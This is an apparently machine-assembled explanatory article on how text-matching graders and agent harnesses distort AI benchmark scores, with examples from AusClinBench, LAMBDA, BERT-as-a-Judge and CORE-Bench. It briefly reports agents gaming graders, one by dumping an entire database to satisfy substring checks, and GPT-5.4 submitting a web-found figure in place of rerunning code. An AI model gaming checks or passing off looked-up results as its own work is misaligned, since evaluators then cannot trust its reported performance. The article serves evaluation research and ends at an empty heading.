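# Text-matching graders and the score ceilings they create in AI evaluation

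## How a text-matching grader limits a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. Usually a program does the scoring by comparing each response with a stored reference answer. In one experiment, the reference answer was "1380" and a language model wrote "In 1380." The program recorded a failure because the two strings differed.

*Writability and the Pathway* (2026), a study of how to write new facts into a model's memory, includes a control test of 50 questions in which the prompt contained the correct fact and the model only had to repeat it. Exact comparison with the reference answer marked 2 of the 50 responses correct, while a search for the reference answer anywhere in the response found it in 49. A response can contain the reference answer and still be false, but the number of correct responses is surely much closer to 49 than to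 2.

A text-matching grader is a program that scores an answer by comparing its text with a stored answer, either exactly or after simple clean-up. It is one kind of rule-based grader, a category that covers any grader that applies fixed rules, including numeric tolerances, algebra software and test suites for computer code. A grader makes a false rejection, or false negative, when it marks correct work wrong, and a false acceptance, or false positive, when it marks wrong work correct. False rejections limit the score. If a grader rejects one correct answer in ten, a system that gets everything right should score about 90 percent. This limit is called the grader ceiling, and in a results table the missing ten points look the same as a weakness of the system.

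Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found exact matching in 81.3 percent of them; 40.7 percent used nothing else. Comparing two strings takes very little computation, gives the same verdict every time, and involves no judgement that a developer could dispute. Fixed rules can also be accurate. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, a test of AI agents that browse websites, used rules that they describe as cheap and fully reproducible, and the rules' verdicts matched those of a language-model judge 99.87 percent of the time. Almost all of the runs in that comparison were successes, though, so the figure is better evidence about false rejections than about false acceptances.

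### From a response to a verdict

Language models usually put their answer somewhere in written reasoning, so the grader has to find it before comparing it with anything, a step called answer extraction. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) describes a model that was asked for a runner's average speed and correctly ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The extraction program read only answers inside a LaTeX box, a typesetting command that frames a final result, so it scored the response as wrong.

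Extraction can also produce an answer that the model never gave. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with options lettered A to J. According to *ABCD* (2026), when the test's evaluation code finds no stated answer, it uses a capital letter from A to J that stands alone in the text. The pronoun "I" fits this pattern, so a response that trails off with "I cannot decide" can count as a choice of option I and be marked correct if option I is the right answer.

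The choice of extraction rule can change a score greatly. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three rules to one frozen set of responses to GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic problems. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37 percent, taking the number after a prescribed marker gave 87.87 percent, and a looser search for phrases and equals signs gave 54.59 percent. Evaluators also disagree about what to do when extraction finds nothing. Lyu counts the response as wrong, while *ABCD* picks an option at random. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early reading, passes the response to a language model and excludes it from the total if it is still unreadable. This could raise the score of a system whose unreadable responses are to the hard questions.

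The grader then cleans up the text to remove differences that should not count. *EffGen* (2026), a software framework for agents built on small models, takes a typical approach to short answers: it converts them to lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and evens out the spaces. If the clean-up removes too little, the grader rejects correct answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested mathematics checkers on rewritten but equivalent answers and found that two settings of a widely used library accepted the fraction ½ but rejected it when a full stop followed. Removing too much makes the grader accept wrong answers. For example, a rule that deletes all punctuation also deletes decimal points and minus signs, which turns 3.5 into 35 and −5 into 5.

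The program then compares what is left with the reference answer. Exact match requires the two strings to be identical, so it rejects "Option A is correct" when the key is "A", an example from *MDK12-Bench* (2025), a collection of school exam questions. It seldom accepts a wrong answer, but it does accept a right answer that comes from faulty reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, treats this as a false acceptance if the designers wanted to reward valid reasoning.

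Substring matching accepts any response that contains the reference answer. It accepts "In 1380." when the reference answer is 1380, but still rejects "12,500" when the reference answer is 12500. It also accepts "It was not 1380" and a list of every year in the century. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent could pass some tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, by printing the entire database, because the output would contain the expected text.

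With a numeric tolerance, any number close enough to the reference answer passes. EffGen's margin for mathematics is 0.01, so it rejects 1234.6 when the reference answer is 1234.56, even though 1234.6 is a correct rounding. A margin that grows with the reference answer can instead accept wrong answers. Xin found a checker with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand that rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one from there up, so that 10,001 passed for 10,000. That may be harmless for a measured length but is wrong for a count. For this reason, *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026) sets the rule for each question in its Turkish-language benchmark, requiring an exact value for years and counts and allowing a small tolerance for ratios, percentages and rounded decimals.

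Symbolic equivalence grading uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal. The symbolic checker in Xin's audit returned no verdict on sets or on unreduced fractions such as 12/36, so a grader that counts a missing verdict as a failure rejects them. Checking only for equality can also let wrong answers pass. If the task is to factor x² − 5x + 6, a response that copies the expression back passes because it is equal to (x − 2)(x − 3).

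Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another, and designers use it to allow for typos. EffGen falls back on it for short answers and accepts anything within two changes. In the example that opened this section, the correct answer "in 1380" fails because, after clean-up, it is still three changes away from "1380" (two letters and a space). The wrong year 1381 is one change away and passes, as do all the other years from 1300 to 1399.

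Computer code is usually graded with unit tests, small programs that run the code and check its output. They accept faulty code when no test covers the fault. KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics chips, varied the input values but never the shape of the data, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Tests can also reject correct code. In one case that Gupta and Joshi report, a language model wrote new tests to repair weak test suites, and 61.9 percent of the new tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

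### The ceiling in numbers

Two error rates are enough to see what these mistakes do to a score. Let q be the share of responses that are truly correct. Let a be the false-rejection rate, the share of correct responses that the grader marks wrong, and b the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong responses that it marks correct. Marks come from correct responses that survive grading and from wrong responses that slip through, so the measured score m is

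m = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

Collecting the terms in q gives

m = b + Jq, where J = 1 − a − b

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this relation to LLM judges, which are language models that decide whether a response is correct. They credit the resulting correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The score is a linear function of q, running from b for a system that gets everything wrong to b + J for one that gets everything right (q = 1). This upper limit equals 1 − a and is the grader ceiling. The slope J, known in statistics as Youden's index, is the fraction of a real difference in quality that appears in the score.

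Lee and colleagues use an example where a is 10 percent and b is 30 percent. The line runs from 30 to 90 percent with a slope of 0.6, so a system that is truly ten points better than its rival looks only six points better. Such a grader scores weak systems too high and strong ones too low, and in this example the switch comes at a true accuracy of 75 percent. At J = 0 every system scores b, so the test carries no information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that working back from m to q becomes unstable when J is small but above zero.

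A score ceiling can exist in a benchmark for a long time before it causes visible problems. Suppose a grader rejects 10 percent of correct responses (a = 10 percent) and accepts no wrong ones (b = 0). If a share q of all responses is correct, the grader wrongly rejects a share qa and rightly rejects a share 1 − q, so false rejections make up qa / (qa + 1 − q) of the recorded failures.

| True accuracy (q) | Measured score (m) | False rejections as a share of recorded failures |
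|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 4% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | 29% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 66% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 91% |

When a system's true accuracy is 30 percent, a researcher who reads 25 recorded failures can expect to find about one false rejection, and might reasonably ignore it. At 95 percent accuracy, about two in three recorded failures are false rejections, although the grader rejects 10 percent of correct answers in both cases. The grader also makes improvements near the top look smaller. A system that goes from 95 to 99 percent accuracy has eliminated four-fifths of its mistakes, yet its recorded failures fall only from 14.5 to 10.9 percent, a drop of about a quarter.

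*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same history for WebArena, an older test of web-browsing agents. It reports that about a fifth of WebArena's tasks have ambiguous instructions or annotation errors. These flaws had little effect while agents scored low, but they now limit how high a performance the benchmark can reliably measure.

### Errors that stick to a question or to a style

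The formula uses one value of a for every question and every system. In practice, false rejections are more common for some questions and systems than for others, and it matters which ones.

Some grading errors affect particular questions. While developing *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, the researchers noticed many models giving the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list of expected answers. Under a strict comparison with that list, every model that gives the synonym loses the point on every run. Repeating the test narrows the error bar around the score, but the score is still too low.

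Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this clustering on 24,998 mathematics problems, with eight responses to each from one small model. The checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a problem, so eight responses carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Xin cautions that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation, since problems also differ in how often the model solves them. Still, the breakdown by type of answer suggests that errors cluster more when their cause is part of the correct answer and so recurs on every attempt. Errors clustered strongly where the answer was a root or an interval, somewhat less for fractions, and hardly at all where the response had a stray space or a unit written out in words, which can vary between attempts.

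Other false rejections depend on the style of the answer, and these distort comparisons between systems. The model in Lyu's example that wrote "B) 5 m/s" was a base model. Its successor, after further training on mathematics, gave the same answer in a box and got the point. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, the training appeared to raise the score by 30.6 points when Lyu used the box-only extractor, but by only 9.8 points when an extractor that accepted either form was applied to the same responses. By the formula, two equally accurate systems with the same b will differ in score by q times the difference between their false-rejection rates, and a reader will naturally mistake that for a difference in ability. Lyu found almost no such effect in a larger pair of models trained with a different recipe. A reader can't tell from an overall error rate, or an overall J, which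 situation applies. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) demonstrates this limitation for models that train against a faulty checker.

### Why a system loses a point

Not every apparent failure is due to the grader. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, sorts apparent failures by where the fault lies. In a model error, the question, reference answer and grader are sound, but the response is wrong. For example, the model writes "1381" when the reference answer is "1380". In a grader error, the question and reference answer are sound, but the grader misjudges the response, for example by rejecting "In 1380." In a benchmark error, the fault is in the question or the reference answer. The event may have happened in 1381, or the question may fit two different events.

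Harness failures can also lower a score. The harness is the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent, and a fault in it can lose the model a point before it has produced an answer. Software settings affect even plain question-and-answer tests. When Verma ran the GSM8K problems with a limit of eight tokens (word fragments) per response, the software cut off every response and the model scored 0.08 percent. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same model scored 93.18 percent. By contrast, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of simple tasks, lost only 5 of 58,752 runs to harness errors.

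The label matters because it determines the repair. Replacing exact match with an LLM judge will probably get "In 1380" accepted, but the judge may still reject the missing synonym. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that judges that work from reference answers alone inherit the gaps in them. The missing synonym is close to a grader error, but it makes more sense to call it a benchmark error, since the answer list needs the repair and the program does not. In OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, 13 of 46 browser tasks broke when real websites changed, in many cases because the checker relied on page elements that had moved or disappeared. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points. This is certainly not a model error, but whether to call it a grader error or a failure of the test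 environment is partly a matter of taste.

It is just as easy to excuse a real mistake. In 132 of the failures in *Humanity's First Exam*, a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of those, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. A substring search might well credit those responses, and so might a sympathetic reader, but they are model errors because the final answer is wrong.

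These distinctions matter for validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. For agents, Zhu and colleagues distinguish task validity from outcome validity. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target ability. A grader ceiling violates outcome validity, which requires the grader to pass an agent when it succeeds and fail it when it does not.

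Whether a grader should reject "In 1380." depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it measures historical knowledge, rejecting that answer makes the score too low, but if the answer has to go into a database field that takes only digits, the extra word is a real fault. Zhu and colleagues count an agent as having failed if it ignores a format the task prescribes. Bean and colleagues prefer to test formatting skills separately and allow retries, so that a formatting error is not mistaken for ignorance. The strict position is more defensible for agents whose output feeds other software, but only if the instructions state the format. Zhu and colleagues found parsers that relied on unstated assumptions, such as an answer beginning with the word "Answer:".

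## Correct short answers rejected for their wording

An unstated rule about wording can lower a model's score and mislead researchers about why it fails. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tests 28 language models on Australian clinical policy, such as which medicines the government subsidises, what a doctor may bill for and when a vaccine is due. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote 142 questions from official schedules and guidelines. Each describes a short scenario and has one answer that a reader can check against the source. The models fill in a form with named fields, and a response counts as correct only if every field matches the reference answer exactly. In one question, a clinic wants to quote its Google reviews on its website. The model has to state whether the law permits this and give the maximum fine, and it gets the point only if it enters both "false" and "60000".

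Every model answered every question twice, once with the question alone (the blind condition) and once with the passage from which Epstein had written the reference answer added (the rule-supplied condition). If a model failed blind but succeeded with the passage, Epstein counted a recall failure, since the model could apply the rule but had not produced it unaided. If it failed both times, he counted a reasoning failure. The difference matters to anyone building a clinical product because software can look up a rule and add it to the prompt, but that is little help to a model that can't apply the rule.

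Wording mismatches tend to be counted as reasoning failures. A model that knows the rule but phrases it differently from the reference answer will often do so with or without the passage, so it fails both times and appears unable to reason. In early September 2026, with 25 models tested, Epstein counted 168 reasoning failures among 3,042 model-question pairs (5.5 percent). When he inspected the questions behind most of them, he found that models had written "the entire limb" where the reference answer was "entire_limb", and "only if clinically necessary" where it was "clinically necessary". A model that typed the range 2–6 with an en dash failed because the reference answer had a hyphen.

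### Fixed answer options and their cost

Eleven questions had free-text reference answers of this kind. Epstein gave each question a fixed list of options, which the prompt displayed and the response form enforced, and reran every model on all eleven. The grader still used exact match, but models now had to pick a string instead of composing one. He took the wrong options from models' earlier answers or from real alternatives within the same rule, so that the right option would not stand out.

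Epstein had converted two of the eleven questions shortly before he counted the 168 apparent reasoning failures. The other nine accounted for 107 of those failures, almost two-thirds, though there were 142 questions in all. After he converted them, they accounted for 16, and the total fell to 77. The remaining 61 failures were unchanged because he did not rerun the other questions.

The number of correct answers among the 107 is hard to determine. A simple clean-up of capital letters, underscores, dashes and leading articles makes 25 of them match the expected answers. Most of the others were paraphrases, which a person has to judge one at a time. The fall from 107 to 16 doesn't give the number either, because the repair made the task easier. It let models choose from a list, which raised the chance of a lucky guess on the converted fields from zero to between 1.3 and 25 percent. Random guessing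 can't explain the whole fall, though. A model with a 25 percent chance of guessing correctly in each condition would still fail both times in 56 percent of cases (0.75 × 0.75), which would leave about 60 of the 107 failures.

Recognition is harder to rule out, since a model may pick out an answer it could not have produced. On one converted question, the share of models answering correctly without the passage rose from zero to 96 percent. Epstein notes that the models may have known the answer all along and worded it differently, or the list of answers may have helped them.

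He also reports a score adjusted for chance. If a random guess succeeds with probability c, a response earns (s − c) / (1 − c), where s is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. With four options, a correct response earns one point and a wrong one loses a third of a point, so a model that guesses at random averages zero. The adjustment doesn't remove any gain from recognizing the correct option.

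The options did not make every question easy. One rule contains the words "unless there are exceptional circumstances", yet 13 of 28 models mistakenly chose the option "no exception applies" with that text in the prompt. Another converted question, about a code for prescribing a subsidised medicine, still got no correct blind answers from the 28 models.

The repair also changed comparisons between models. Every blind score rose, but the gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 points. Before the repair, the confidence interval of Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the cheaper models, overlapped with that of every more expensive model. Afterwards, the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra, were clearly ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

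Twenty-four questions still have a free-text field. Epstein estimates that his clean-up would turn 20 of the 458 wrong answers on them into right ones, and concludes that the remaining penalty for wording is small. That may be optimistic. The same clean-up fixed fewer than a quarter of the 107 earlier failures, so 20 is better read as a minimum. Fixed options could replace these fields too, but they only suit questions with a short list of plausible answers. They are much less useful for physics formulas, which have many equivalent forms, or for the free-form replies that string checks grade in tests of web agents.

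Neither options nor clean-up can fix a wrong reference answer. One question asks how long an Aboriginal teenager should keep taking preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. Epstein's reference answer, ten years or until age 21, came from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had changed the minimum to five years in 2020. Because of this benchmark error, the grader rejected the 19 models that gave the current rule and accepted the 8 that gave the old one. Disagreement from most models does not prove that a reference answer is wrong, though. On a billing question, eight of nine models agreed with each other and contradicted the official source.

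### Finding the answer in an agent's output

The form in AusClinBench at least shows the grader where to look, but a data-analysis agent produces code, tables and commentary, and its answer may be anywhere among them. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) measured how much this matters for LAMBDA, an open-source system in which one model writes and runs code and another checks it for errors. They gave it 153 tasks, each with a question, a data file and a single number as the reference answer. An annotator read every transcript and judged 72 of the answers correct, meaning within 3 percent of the reference answer. From these labels, Zheng and Hsu calculated each grader's recall, the share of correct answers it accepts, which equals one minus the false-rejection rate.

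| Grader | Correct answers accepted (of 72) | Recall | Measured score on 153 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, last number in the output | 19 | 26% | 12% |
| Strict, numbers from the most relevant block | 62 | 86% | 41% |
| Lenient, with a language model reading the full output | 70 | 97% | 46% |
| Human annotator | 72 | 100% | 47% |

The simplest grader takes the last number in the output and accepts it if it lies within 2 percent of the reference answer. LAMBDA ends its turns with suggestions for next steps, so the last number is often a step number. In other cases it is a confidence level or a position in a list. Zheng and Hsu call this grader a heuristic parser. Because of it, a system that was right on 47 percent of tasks could score only 12 percent.

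Their improved version, the keyword-anchored parser, splits the output into blocks and scores each one for relevance. A block scores higher the more words it shares with the question, with a bonus for phrases such as "the answer is". The parser collects the numbers in the best block, leaving out line numbers and the like, and the grader checks the one nearest to the reference answer. The tolerance is still 2 percent, so the gain of 60 percentage points in recall came from better extraction.

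The parser could fail even on an easy task. One question asked for the probability that a borrower owned a home or had a mortgage. LAMBDA calculated and printed the correct figure, 0.61, then printed the first rows of a table with 55 columns. The parser chose the block containing the code and extracted 2, the number of decimal places in the rounding command. In a second run, LAMBDA made the same calculation, the parser chose the right block, and the answer passed.

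The lenient grader rechecks every answer that the strict one rejects. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, extracts from the full output the number that the agent presents as its answer, and this number must be within 3 percent of the reference answer. The lenient grader rejected only 2 of the 72 correct answers.

None of the graders accepted any of the 81 answers that the annotator judged wrong. That is encouraging, but with only 81 cases, the true false-acceptance rate could still be up to about 4 percent. The annotator's tolerance also hides some mistakes. The home-ownership question asks for an answer rounded to two decimal places, and the correct answer is 0.61. An answer of 0.62 would be wrong, but it is within 2 percent, so both graders would accept it and the annotator would have counted it as correct. There was only one annotator, who could see the automatic verdicts during the first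 stage of the review. The lenient grader also came from the same family of models as the agent.

### A follow-up prompt that asks for the answer again

All the figures in the table depend on a follow-up prompt, which Zheng and Hsu call a nudge. LAMBDA is designed for conversation, so it often stops to ask a question or offer suggestions instead of giving the final answer a benchmark requires. Whenever the parser found no number, or more than three candidates, the software around LAMBDA prompted it to state a single numerical answer and added "Respond with ONLY the number". The software sent at most two of these prompts per task.

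The prompt was sent in 98 of the 153 tasks and produced a gradable answer in 94 of those, raising the share of tasks with a gradable answer from 36 to 97 percent. Without the prompt, recall would have been 24 percent for the strict grader with the better parser and 35 percent for the lenient grader.

Those two low figures probably exaggerate the graders' mistakes, because the annotator's labels describe the finished transcripts, and in many cases the agent may not have given an answer before the follow-up. When Zheng and Hsu ran the lenient grader on the earlier output for the 94 tasks, it found an answer in only 16, and 8 of those were wrong. Long-winded output may explain some of the other 78 cases, but unfinished work explains at least one. When asked for the event rate of a Poisson distribution, LAMBDA first displayed a few rows of data and asked which column to use. After one follow-up,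 it calculated the correct rate, 4.4, but added three numbered suggestions, which left the parser with nine candidate numbers. After a second follow-up, it replied with only "4.4".

Zheng and Hsu regard the prompt mainly as a reminder of the answer format, because repeating the original question in it made almost no difference. The lenient grader passed 45.8 percent of tasks with the question and 46.4 percent without it. Even so, an agent scored this way had extra turns, so it would be unfair to compare its score with that of an agent that had only one.

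In another task the graders were right to reject the answer. LAMBDA calculated 0.006 for a p-value (a measure of how surprising the data would be if a hypothesis were true), but the reference answer was 0.012. The agent had used a one-sided test, which counts surprising results in only one direction, while the reference answer was based on a two-sided test. Zheng and Hsu call the agent's choice statistically defensible, so one could argue that the benchmark was at fault for not specifying the test. The graders were not at fault, because the two numbers differ and even a more flexible text comparison should not accept one for the other.

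### Wrong decisions based on the scores

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models, and false rejections can change how the models rank. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) gave 15 sets of questions to 36 models and asked them to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. A regular expression, or regex, which is a search pattern for text, extracted what followed those words. Fixed rules then compared it with the reference answer, using exact match for multiple choice, word overlap for questions about a passage, and algebra software for mathematics. To count the correct answers, the researchers used an LLM judge, whose verdicts matched those of human annotators in 97.5 percent of 3,212 checks.

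The table compares some models' regex scores with their accuracy according to the judge. It separates points lost because the regex found no answer from points lost in the comparison that followed. A positive number means the regex method gave a model more credit than the judge did.

| Model and type of question | Total change in points | Answer not found | Mismatch after extraction | Average change in rank |
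|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 18 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6 |
| Gemma-3 27B, questions about a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | down 2 |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13 |

On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B dropped 18 places out of 36 on average, while Gemma-3 4B, one-eighth its size, rose six. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen fell 26 places. A large loss of points does not always lower a model's rank by much. Gemma-3 27B lost even more points on questions about a passage but slipped only two places, because every other model lost points on them too.

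False rejections can also lead a developer to distrust a model's confidence. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports a pilot experiment in which two models answered factual questions and stated how likely each answer was to be correct. A developer can use these probabilities as they are or recalibrate them with a formula fitted to graded answers. Developers usually choose the option with the lower Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The researchers fitted and chose the recalibration rules using exact-match grades. Human annotators then graded 141 answers that had not been used in the choice.

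Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. With exact-match grading, the chosen rules beat the models' own probabilities by 0.239 on the Brier score. Replacing only the grades with human ones, for the same answers and predictions, reversed the ranking, and the rules were worse by 0.103.

A little algebra explains the reversal. Suppose method A gives an answer the probability p and method B gives it the probability r. Let y be the true outcome and s the grader's verdict, both either 0 or 1. Method A's squared error minus method B's is (p − s)² − (r − s)² according to the grader, and (p − y)² − (r − y)² in truth. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

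−2(p − r)(s − y)

For a false rejection, s is 0 and y is 1, so this becomes 2(p − r). If A is the less confident method, the result is negative, which favours A because lower error is better.

In one case from the study, the model assigned a probability of 1.00 to a correct answer, and recalibration lowered this to 0.72. Because the answer was correct, the original probability has a squared error of 0 and the recalibrated one has 0.08. Exact match rejected the answer, which changes the errors to 1.00 and 0.52 and makes recalibration appear much better. All of exact match's mistakes were false rejections, so they all favoured the less confident method.

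The effect on users could be large. If a system showed only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the chosen rules would withhold 57.4 more correct answers per 100 than the original probabilities would, and only 7.8 more wrong ones. But the finding needs a larger test. On a new set of questions, the chosen rule was worse by only 0.017, which could be due to chance. At a stricter threshold of 0.9, where the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times the reward for a correct one, just 19 answers determine whether the rules help or hurt.

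Substring matching reduced the false rejections from 48 to 19, but it also accepted 2 of the 26 wrong answers. J, the fraction of a real difference in quality that shows up in the scores, rises from 0.58 to 0.76. The tradeoff therefore looks worthwhile for comparing systems of this kind, though it may not be where a wrong answer does serious harm.

Better matching could not have corrected the grading of all 48 answers, because some of the reference answers were wrong or incomplete. The researchers audited the reference lists for 52 questions and found 11 of them partly wrong. One question asked for both the source and the end of a river, but the list gave only the end. In a later sample, a list named Cleveland as Ohio's largest city, though the largest is now Columbus. LLM judges also scored 26 correct answers that had been labeled wrong based on the reference lists. Judges that saw only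 those lists gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges that received retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

### When the format is part of the task

A strict benchmark designer could argue that an answer in the wrong form is a wrong answer. This is fair if other software reads the output and the task states the format, as with the database field that takes only digits. Many applications need a set format, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives JSON, a standard way of structuring data, as an example.

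AusClinBench's form specified the names of the fields but not the wording of free-text answers, so a model could not know whether the grader required an underscore or a hyphen. The lists of options supplied this information by showing the permitted strings in the prompt. A model that writes something else after seeing them has made a real mistake.

Some models do break a clearly stated format. Llama-3 70B lost 29 points in mathematics because the regex could not find its answers, and on one set of competition problems the regex failed on 92 percent of the model's responses. A low score is a fair measure of how well the model follows instructions, but it badly misrepresents the model's mathematical ability, since most of the lost points were for correct solutions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that keeping to a format is an important skill, but argue that it should not affect scores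 for knowledge or reasoning.

Reporting two scores can separate these skills. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest in solving linguistics puzzles, compares answers with the reference answers by position, so one missing line can cause all the later answers in the same group to be marked wrong. The organisers also scored leading models after a light clean-up that removed item labels and repaired similar slips but could not fix empty answers. Claude Opus rose from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0, while models whose output was already clean kept the same score.

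Models can lose points even when they follow the answer format. The three larger Gemma-3 models almost always gave a readable final answer to questions about a passage, yet they lost between 28 and 31 points. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute this to wordy answers. A strict designer could still defend the penalty, because the prompt asked for the exact words from the passage. A full sentence after "Final answer:" breaks that instruction even though the regex can extract it.

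Mathematics is a cleaner test, since the prompt asked only for "the computed solution". Falcon-3 7B solved a geometry problem and wrote "Final answer:" followed by the correct number, 45, in a LaTeX box. The grader rejected the answer because of the box, which the instructions had not forbidden, so this is a grader error even on the strict view. Such mismatches were common. On the competition problems, Gemma-3 27B lost 27 points to mismatches that occurred after the regex had extracted an answer.

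Another experiment by the same researchers also suggests that answers the regex fails to find are the smaller part of the problem. They trained a small language model to judge answers and first used it only where the regex had found nothing. The share of correct verdicts rose from 88.8 to 90.5 percent on multiple choice, from 73.0 to 75.2 percent on passages, and from 87.3 to 89.9 percent in mathematics. When the model judged every answer, the shares were 97.7, 89.2 and 93.9 percent. The model had learned from the verdicts of the same LLM judge that defined the correct labels, which probably inflates its scores, but the difference between the two uses of the model is large.

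Strict formats can also make the answers themselves worse. In the linguistics contest, 33 teams tried having their models write out their reasoning. This lowered scores on average, because the extra text made extraction harder and used up time, and none of the top six teams kept it. But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that the 36 models averaged 73.6 percent accuracy when the prompt allowed reasoning before the final line and 43.1 percent when it allowed only the final line. A designer who demands a bare answer to make grading easier may therefore reduce false rejections but cause more model errors.

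## CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95% without a new model

The software around a model, called a harness, can affect its score even more than the format of its answers. In late 2025, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the CORE-Bench benchmark rose from 42 to 95 percent in about a week, with no change to the model. A researcher ran the model in a different harness, and the benchmark's developers then corrected their grading by hand.

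CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report the results. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built it from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science, and set aside 45 for testing. They first ran each paper's code themselves to make sure it worked. On the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent receives the code, the data and a README file. It has to install the software the code depends on, work out which command to run, find the right output and write its answers to a file. A typical question asks for a neural network's test accuracy after a certain round of training, or for a correlation shown in a plot.

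Each paper comes with one to eight questions, and the agent passes the task only if it answers all of them correctly. This makes it unlikely to pass by luck, since every task has at least one question that is hard to guess, but it also compounds grading errors. If a grader wrongly rejected 2 percent of correct answers at random, an agent that answered all eight questions correctly would fail 15 percent of the time.

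### How much came from the harness

Kapoor (2025) reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench when run in a harness called CORE-Agent. His team's public leaderboard tests many models in the same harness so that their scores are comparable. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, where it scored 78 percent under the original grading. Carlini also pointed out several grading errors. After the team checked the disputed answers by hand, the score rose to 95 percent.

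The new harness therefore added about 36 points and the new grading about 18, so the harness accounted for two-thirds of the rise. This split could depend on the order of the two changes, because the grader may have rejected correct answers from CORE-Agent as well. The team changed the grades of eight tasks and removed one. If the grader had also wrongly failed CORE-Agent on all eight, its corrected score would be 27 of 44 tasks, or 61 percent. That is still 34 points below Claude Code's score, so on these counts the harness matters more in either order.

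The advantage of Claude Code did not extend to every model, though. These are the scores under the original grading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The reversal for Opus 4.1 is four tasks in single runs, so it could be chance. The gap for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks, which is much less likely to be chance. Kapoor is unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

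Later runs suggest that the 36-point gain was specific to one model in two particular set-ups. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested several models on CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected version with 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82 percent in CORE-Agent and 90 percent in Claude Code, a gap of only three tasks. The grading fixes can't explain all of CORE-Agent's rise from 42 percent, since even eight extra passes would have brought it only to 61. Many of the tasks were different, and perhaps the run settings were too. In the new runs, CORE-Agent had up to five hours per task while Claude Code had 45 minutes, and five of Claude Code's seven failures across two models were timeouts. With the newer Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent passed all 39 tasks and Claude Code passed 36.

 

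A harness can change how a model goes about a task. One task was to run a classification program and report its AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. In the CORE-Agent harness, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a figure from a different experiment. In OpenAI's Codex CLI harness, the same model hit a crash, traced it to a file path that was too long, changed one setting and got the right answer. The grader correctly rejected the first answer and accepted the second.

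### A range with no width

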